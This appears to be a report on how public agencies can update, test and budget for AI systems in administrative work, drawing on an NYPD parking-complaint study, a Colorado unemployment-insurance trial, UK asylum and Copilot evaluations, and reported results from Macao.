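A larger check used 21 city cameras and software that detected illegal parking and automatically filed 588 complaints in a week. *Why Does the NYPD Ignore So Many Parking Complaints?*, the researchers' article in Vital City, reports that vehicles were still parked illegally in more than 52% of cases when the police closed the complaint. Some of these vehicles may have arrived after an officer left. But the police closed about 9% of the complaints in under a minute, and one in 14 seconds, which left little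 time for a visit. They issued 16 tickets, fewer than 3 for every 100 complaints, according to Streetsblog's *Study Exposes NYPD's Systemic Failure to Enforce Safety-Related Parking Violations* (2024).

Closing times were therefore a poor measure of clear streets, though this evidence doesn't prove that officers closed complaints early to improve their figures. Training software on these records would make things worse, because the software would learn that complaints about blocked bike lanes usually need no action and might rank them last. The Department of Investigation recommends that police supply a photograph and the officer's identification number before closing a complaint. A city can also keep filing test complaints, since their results don't depend on what officers write.

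Public mood is an even easier measure to distort. Cheong and colleagues report the "quality of public interaction" as a 25% rise in interactions with government posts and a 20% rise in their reach. A post about a flooded school can attract many interactions and reach many people while the school stays flooded. Negative comments may become rarer because the government fixed the problem, but also because residents gave up or moved to a private chat group. An agency that trained a model to reduce negative comments would reward all three outcomes equally.

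### A safe way to update

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* warns that an update meant to improve a model can also introduce new errors that overall scores hide. For example, if a model gets 90% of 10,000 cases right, and an update fixes 300 of its errors but introduces 300 new ones, the model still scores 90%.

Besides regular updates, the Cyberspace Administration of China requires tests before launch, monitoring afterwards, and a ledger of the source, type and amount of training data. It does not mention a way back to the previous version. A fuller procedure would have five parts:

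1. The agency sets aside test cases that nobody uses for training, with answers from independent checks instead of past approvals. It tests each version on these and on the newest cases, and counts how many answers changed and for which groups.
2. Someone other than the builder approves the release, against limits that the agency set before it saw the results.
3. The new version first runs unseen beside the old one, then handles a small share of cases, then more.
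4. The agency records the model, instructions, documents, thresholds and training data that make up each version.
5. The old version stays ready to run, and a named official can switch back to it the same day.

Adam and colleagues point out that running a new version unseen can't show how its errors affect its future training data, because nobody acts on its output. The small release is useful only if officials check the cases. If the new version handles 500 cases and its error rate has risen from 2% to 5%, a full check would find about 25 errors instead of 10. Checking only 50 of the cases would find two or three instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

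Retraining can also change the model's confidence scores, so the agency has to recalculate the thresholds that determine which cases go to officials. If the agency switches back to an earlier version, it should remove the faulty version's errors from the training data. Otherwise the next version may learn them again.

### Why weekly retraining can be worse than quarterly

Frequent retraining lets the model learn from recent cases sooner. But edits arrive within minutes, while an appeal may take three months, so a model that the agency retrains every week learns from thousands of approvals before anyone has found out which were wrong.

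The agency also can't check a weekly version properly. Suppose it checks 600 random cases a quarter, or about 46 a week, and the error rate doubles from 2% to 4%. In a week, officials would expect to find about two errors instead of one, and they probably wouldn't notice the increase. Over a quarter, they would expect 24 instead of 12, which they would be more likely to notice. With weekly updates, the agency would also have to store 52 versions a year for appeals, and officials would have little time to learn each version's weaknesses.

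The update schedule matters more when the agency discards old data. In the simulations by Adam and colleagues, frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones when the model kept all its earlier training data. They did much more harm when each update dropped the oldest data, because more of the remaining data then came from cases the model had already influenced. Suppose an agency starts with 20,000 carefully checked examples and adds 1,000 approved letters a week, 40 of them wrong. After 13 weeks, errors make up 1.6% of the whole set. If the agency trained only on the latest week's letters, errors would make up 4%.

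In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with real records from 496 young people with diabetes. They split the data into six periods and retrained a model to predict weeks with dangerously high blood sugar. Training on all the past data, or on a random sample of it, gave the most accurate and stable predictions. Training on only the latest period gave less stable predictions and larger differences in accuracy between groups. Leaving the model unchanged was not always the worst choice, so an agency can reasonably skip an update that fails its tests.

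When the law changes, the agency should correct or remove the old examples the change affects. Staff can update the document store on the day a law takes effect, without waiting for a quarterly schedule. If the software starts making dangerous mistakes, the agency should switch back or turn off that function at once.

### When to change the rule instead

Some problems persist however good the model is. Suppose an office refuses claims when a form arrives late, but its letters asking for the form often arrive after the deadline. The software drafts the refusals correctly under the rule, but officials feel sorry for the claimants and rewrite many refusals as approvals.

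If the office retrains on those edits, the model will start recommending approval of late forms in some cases, depending on which officials did the editing. The office will then have changed its policy without anyone deciding to, and perhaps against the law. The office should keep these edits out of the training data and show them to whoever can extend the deadline or send the letters earlier.

An agency can recognise such cases by checking whether the output was right under the current rule. If it was wrong, the software or its documents need fixing. If it was right but the result was still bad, the fault probably lies in the rule, the budget or the service. The blocked drain, for example, needs more frequent cleaning. If an emergency visit costs $600 and a cleaning costs $150, four extra cleanings a year pay for themselves if they prevent one flood.

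Retraining is often easier because a technical team can do it without asking anyone, while a new cleaning schedule needs money from another department. The official who approves each quarterly update could therefore also receive a list of the problems that keep recurring despite correct outputs. Each problem would go to a named person with the power to change the rule or the budget. Before the next update, that person would have to make the change or give written reasons for refusing.

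## Testing whether the system improves on what it replaced

A system can pass every test on its updates and still do no better than officials working without it. An agency can find out only by comparing the two, and a trial in Colorado shows how much the result depends on the comparison it chooses. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran the trial with the US Department of Labor and the state agency that handles unemployment insurance, and reported it in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*.

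### The Colorado trial

People who lose their jobs through no fault of their own generally qualify for unemployment insurance if they earned enough beforehand. An adjudicator, the official who decides the claim, reads the worker's and the employer's accounts. If the accounts conflict, or the worker mentions something like unsafe staffing, the adjudicator sends follow-up questions, and the exchange can take weeks. Magesh and colleagues watched adjudicators at work and saw that writing these questions was slow and tedious. Many kept old questions in a spreadsheet and searched it for one they could edit to fit the claim.

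The researchers built two models. The first reads a claim and suggests topics to ask about, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator picks topics and can add instructions, and the second model then drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit.

Both models were small, 8-billion-parameter versions of the open-weight model Llama 3. They ran in a secure cloud environment that the agency controls, because claimants' data had to stay there. To fine-tune the drafting model, the researchers needed instructions paired with the questions they should lead to, but the old files contained only the questions. So they had three larger models write an instruction that could have produced each real set of questions, and trained the drafting model on 46,000 of these pairs. They used only the work of adjudicators whom managers rated among the most experienced, and had a larger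 model tidy the wording first.

Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. None of the eight had worked on these claims before. Each adjudicator handled ten claims a week, with the tool one week and without it the next, and a random draw decided which came first. Every claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. That should have produced 800 drafts, but the total was 788 because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

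The software timed the drafting. Six quality-assurance staff and senior managers then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather send. Some pairs included the questionnaire the agency had sent at the time, or one the model had written alone.

The tool saved an average of 4 seconds a draft, which could easily be due to chance. The trial probably could not have detected a real saving or loss of less than about half a minute. Adjudicators also asked slightly more questions with the tool, an average of 4.3 per questionnaire instead of 3.8. Over 10,000 questionnaires, that would be 5,000 more questions for claimants and employers to answer.

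| Questionnaires compared | Comparisons | What the reviewers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with AI v adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear difference |
| AI alone v the one really sent | 90 | AI 54%, the one sent 31%, the rest equal |
| Adjudicator alone v the one really sent | 105 | Adjudicator in the trial 56%, the one sent 26%, the rest equal |
| Adjudicator with AI v AI alone | 202 | Adjudicator with AI, strongly |

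The 54% to 31% preference is the weakest of the three. If reviewers had no real preference, a gap that large would still appear about one time in ten.

### Why the tests disagreed

An agency relying on a user survey would probably have bought the tool. All eight adjudicators found it very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly. But only half thought it saved them time, and none could see what they would have written without it. According to the adjudicators, the tool helped them quickly confirm that an easy claim needed little work, but on a complicated claim they spent the time it saved on editing the draft. People can reasonably like a tool that makes a dull task more pleasant, but that does not show that claimants get better questions. Magesh and colleagues cite an experiment in which software engineers with AI help wrote less secure code but were more confident that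 it was secure.

Reviewers preferred the model's drafts to the questionnaires the agency had sent in the past, but adjudicators working without AI improved on those old questionnaires by at least as much. Something about the trial had improved everyone's work. An agency that compared only the AI-assisted drafts with its old questionnaires would have credited the software with that improvement, which would also have favoured buying it.

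The controlled comparison avoids this mistake because both groups worked under the same conditions. It found no overall gain in speed or quality.

Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the good work of the unassisted adjudicators, and each one would lead an agency to do something different:

- The eight may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator. If so, the tool might still help weaker or newer staff.
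- They had no backlog, and the trial's screen put all the relevant facts in one place. If that made the difference, the agency could improve its screens and hire more people without buying any AI.
- They may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. That care would probably fade after the researchers left, and the tool might then make more of a difference.

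The trial can't separate these explanations, and all three may be partly true.

The researchers conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions, and would therefore probably improve quality in practice, especially during a surge in claims. This is plausible but a little generous. Reviewers in the trial preferred unassisted adjudicators' drafts to the model's unedited ones. Adjudicators sent only 22% of the model's drafts unedited, and their editing clearly improved the rest. During a surge they would probably edit less, so the assisted questionnaires would come to resemble the model's unedited ones. These might still be better than what overworked staff write by hand, but only a test during a busy period could confirm it.

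Some evidence suggests that the tool made adjudicators' work more alike. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred other adjudicators' questionnaires to the pair's when the tool was not used, but this gap disappeared when it was. This could matter a great deal to claimants, whose benefits should not depend on which official opens the file. But the evidence comes from only two people, whom the researchers selected based on their answers to a survey about the tool. A larger trial should test for the effect from the start.

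### What the trial leaves open

Because the claims were old, nobody answered the new questions. The trial measured how experienced staff rated the questionnaires, which may differ from how well the questionnaires bring out the facts. Magesh and colleagues want later work to measure the rounds of questions, the time to a decision and the rate of appeals. A tool that saved no drafting time could still be worth having if it helped staff ask the right question first. If each exchange takes ten days, avoiding one means a claimant is paid ten days sooner, while saving five minutes of drafting makes almost no difference to them.

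The eight adjudicators were not a random sample either, because the agency chose them partly for their interest and availability, with input from managers. All the claims came from people who had quit, so the results may not apply to dismissals. Unlike those who ran the Los Angeles experiment with caseworkers, the researchers did not plant errors in the drafts, so nobody knows how many of the model's mistakes the adjudicators caught.

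The models are also old. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and an agency could now run a much better open-weight model on similar equipment. Better drafts would need less editing, so a trial today might well find that the system saves time. But adjudicators would still have to read each claim closely enough to judge the draft, and that reading may take up most of the time they spend on a claim.

### What British departments measured

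The savings were much larger in two pilots in the UK asylum system. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and another that searches the official guidance on each country. Officials with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Officials with the search tool saved 37 minutes a case. When quality reviewers checked a sample of decisions, a similar share passed in both groups.

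The comparison groups make this better evidence than a satisfaction survey. But the Home Office picked the units because they were available, and officials logged their own times. The pilots were also too small to check whether outcomes changed for each group of applicants.

The 23-minute saving also excludes the time technical specialists spent checking every summary before officials saw it. They removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. If each check took 15 minutes, the average saving would fall to about 6 minutes a case, because every summary would need a check but only 91% would save any time. The Home Office could drop the checks in normal use, but officials would then receive the faulty summaries too.

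It is also unclear how officials saved the 23 minutes. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. Some officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, so it may have spared them a second reading of a transcript they already knew. They may also have skimmed the transcript the first time, which would produce the same measured saving at much greater risk to the applicant. The office could find out by recording which pages officials open. The summary tool was in regular use by 27 April 2026, when the department was still setting out how to evaluate it.

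Two British evaluations of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, show how estimates of time saved depend on the method. The government's *M365 Copilot Experiment Findings Report* estimated a saving of 26 minutes a day from users' own reports, without a comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions also surveyed non-users, and estimated 19 minutes in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The trials involved different people, so the comparison group may not explain the whole difference. The 19 minutes may still be too high, because many of the users had volunteered and nobody had measured their work beforehand.

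If all 3,549 licence holders in that trial saved 19 minutes a day, the department would gain about 1,100 hours a day, or roughly 150 full-time posts. But the savings would come a few minutes at a time, which makes them hard to use to shorten a queue. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, found no evidence that saved time had raised productivity, although 72% of users were satisfied. Colleagues without the tool had not noticed any improvement either.

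That department's method of counting is worth copying. The evaluators counted time as lost if a user threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot was there. They also watched eleven people do set tasks. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that Copilot users made slides more than seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Copilot users also analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately than people without the tool, although users' diaries had suggested a possible saving. The numbers are rough because so few people were observed, but the conflict with the diaries is a good reason to time people directly.

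Research outside government has found similar results. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that in controlled experiments AI usually makes writing faster but has mixed effects on quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer-service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, shows that a gain in one step can be much smaller across the whole job. An AI assistant cut the time staff took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% but shortened the whole chat by only 1.1%. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but came back within three days about as often as before, so the assistant had probably not solved more of their problems.

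### The Macao report's gains

The results Cheong and colleagues report for their Macao projects are much more impressive than Colorado's. An urgent report on public opinion took one hour instead of four. Their other main results are the accuracy figures mentioned earlier, 90% for recognising intent in Cantonese and over 96% for final handling after review by officials.

The faster reports are believable. Software can collect and group thousands of posts far more quickly than a clerk with a keyword search, and the task resembles the kinds of writing and summarising that AI has speeded up elsewhere. But a reader can't tell how much of the saving would survive a careful test. Cheong and colleagues mention a "clear control group" that used manual recording and keyword searches, and give no further details of it. A city that wanted to rely on the result would need to know:

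- how many reports each group wrote, and whether they covered the same events
- who wrote them, and whether chance or a manager decided who got the software
- whether the hour includes the time officials spent checking and correcting the report
- whether independent readers found the faster reports as accurate and useful
- who did the timing

The last question matters because the association designed the system it was evaluating. Its staff may have measured everything fairly, but they had reason to hope for a good result. The Colorado researchers also tested their own tool, but they hid from reviewers which drafts it had produced and published the result even though it disappointed them.

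Cheong and colleagues also report that the "processing efficiency" of routine replies and content rose by 75%. This could mean that the time per reply fell by 75%, as in the cut from four hours to one, or that officials write 75% more replies in the same time. Under the first reading, an official writes four replies in the time one used to take. Under the second, the official writes 1.75, and the time for each falls by only 43%.

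The accuracy figures are even harder to interpret. The 90% figure describes whether the software understood a message, while the 96% figure describes whether the case was eventually handled properly, so the six-point difference doesn't show how much officials' review improved accuracy. Suppose a resident sarcastically calls the new bus timetable "really clever" because the bus no longer stops at the hospital. The software takes this as praise, but an official who knows about the hospital stop sends the message to the transport office anyway. The case is handled correctly even though the software misread the intent. The software might also correctly recognise a complaint that an official then sends to the wrong department.

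Even if both figures measured the same thing, the comparison would leave out officials working without the software. A system that handled 96% of cases properly would be slightly worse than officials who already handled 97% properly, but much better than officials who handled 85%. The number of cases also matters, because 96 right out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 90% to 99%, while 960 out of 1,000 would narrow that to between 95% and 97%.

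The alert figures have a similar problem, since one of them could mean two very different things. Another city should therefore treat the gains as a reason to run its own test and should not assume them in its budget, although none of this shows that the Macao system performs badly.

### A plan for testing a new system

Suppose an office decides 12,000 benefit claims a year and wants to try software that drafts its decisions. It should start measuring about two months before it introduces the software, because it can't recover a baseline later. It would record how long each step takes, how long claimants wait and how many appeal. Experienced officials would also decide 400 closed claims again without seeing the original decisions, which takes 100 hours at 15 minutes each. If they find 24 errors, the error rate is 6%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 9%.

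The office then needs a comparison group in live work, with a real queue and real replies from claimants. It should choose the officials at random, including some who dislike the software. It could alternate weeks with and without the software, as in Colorado, which compares each official with themselves and so needs fewer people. But officials may remember the software's suggestions during their weeks without it, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. Giving the software to only some officials avoids this, but requires more officials because they differ so much.

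The office could sensibly add a third group, whose officials would get the cheapest improvements that involve no AI, such as a screen that shows the whole claim at once and a shared collection of the best standard questions. Colorado's unassisted adjudicators did well with a better screen and no backlog, so the office may be able to get most of the benefit without a model. It would not learn this from a test that compares only AI with the old arrangement.

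The number of cases the office must check depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 6% to 4%, it needs roughly 1,900 checked cases in each group. At 15 minutes a case, checking both groups takes 950 hours, or more than half of one official's working year. Detecting a fall from 6% to 3% takes about 750 cases in each group, or 375 hours of checking. These figures assume that the cases are independent, and the office will need more cases if a few officials make most of the errors. A small town could share the work with others that are considering the same software.

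The office should count wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals separately and break both down by group of residents, because an average can easily hide a new problem.

| Claimants | Claims | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who write in the main official language | 900 | 45 (5%) | 36 (4%) |
| Those who write in another language | 100 | 5 (5%) | 12 (12%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 48 (4.8%) |

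The overall error rate falls slightly, while the second group's more than doubles. If the office checks claims purely at random, it will see too few from small groups to notice this increase. It should therefore check extra claims from those groups and adjust for them when it calculates the overall rate.

The office should count all the staff time that claims require, including time spent correcting drafts, answering calls from confused claimants, hearing appeals and maintaining the software. It should also measure how long claimants wait from application to decision, both on average and for the slowest tenth. Even much faster drafting can leave the wait unchanged if a claim then spends three weeks waiting for a reviewer.

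The office should give some claims to several officials each, as in Colorado, to test whether the software makes decisions more consistent. It can then check whether the answers they agree on are right, since the software could lead them all to the same mistake.

Finally, the office has to decide in advance what would make it stop using the system. Once a manager has announced a success and staff have changed their habits, almost any result can look like a reason to continue for another quarter. These stopping conditions would suit the office in the example.

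| What happens | What the office does |
|---|---|
| A fault wrongly refuses or stops someone's benefit, and may affect others | Turns off that function the same day and reopens similar cases |
| A monthly check of 200 refusals finds 12 or more errors, when the baseline is 6 | Suspends drafting of refusals until it finds the cause |
| One group's error rate rises clearly above its baseline | Returns that group's claims to the old process |
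| Claimants wait longer after three months than before | Moves staff to wherever claims are piling up, or suspends the trial |
| After six months, errors, waits and total staff time are no better | Ends the trial and does not renew the contract |

The second condition allows for chance variation. If the true rate of wrongful refusals stays the same, a month with 12 or more errors will occur only about once every four or five years. If the rate doubles, the office has about a 90% chance of crossing the limit within three months.

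An office is more likely to leave out the final condition than any other. Software that neither harms nor helps can stay in use for years because nobody has a reason to complain about it.

The office should also set a date for publishing the results. In March 2025, Britain's Department for Business and Trade finished a trial of an AI tool it had built itself. The evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out on 28 September 2026, two months after a new department had replaced the old one. Any public body choosing a similar tool in the meantime had to do so without the evaluation.

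### A budget in which drafting gets faster

The same office could use the budget below to judge its results. Staff time costs $48 an hour. The software cuts the time to draft a decision from 20 minutes to 8, but officials now spend 12 minutes checking each draft against the file, up from 5 minutes for a quick look at their own work. Appeals rise from 4% of claims to 5%, and each appeal takes two hours.

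| Work in a year | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting 12,000 decisions | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Checking them | 1,000 | 2,400 |
| Appeals | 960 | 1,200 |
| Random checks of finished cases | 0 | 240 |
| Updating the rules and the test questions | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 5,960 | 5,940 |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that its software cuts drafting time by 60% and saves 2,400 hours a year, worth $115,200. But the office as a whole saves only 20 hours a year, worth $960. If the software costs $30,000 a year to run and support, the office loses about $29,000 a year.

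Checking time makes the most difference. Each extra minute spent checking a draft adds 200 hours of work a year, costing $9,600. If officials could check a draft properly in 8 minutes, perhaps with a better screen, the office would come out about $9,400 ahead; at almost exactly 9 minutes, it would break even. The office should therefore time the checking during the trial, and pay to make checking easier before paying for faster drafting.

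A manager could also balance the budget by telling officials to go back to 5 minutes a check, which would save 1,400 hours, or $67,200. But if the rushed checks missed errors in another 2% of claims, 240 more people would get a wrong decision. At the earlier figure of $400 per error, this would cost $96,000, mostly to claimants. The budget should therefore include the cost of errors as well as staff time.

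An office might still choose to pay the $29,000. If the trial showed that the software prevented 100 wrong decisions a year, preventing them would be worth $40,000 at $400 each, which would justify the cost even if the system saved no staff time. The office would then be paying for accuracy, so it should not promise its finance department any savings or cut posts because it expects them.
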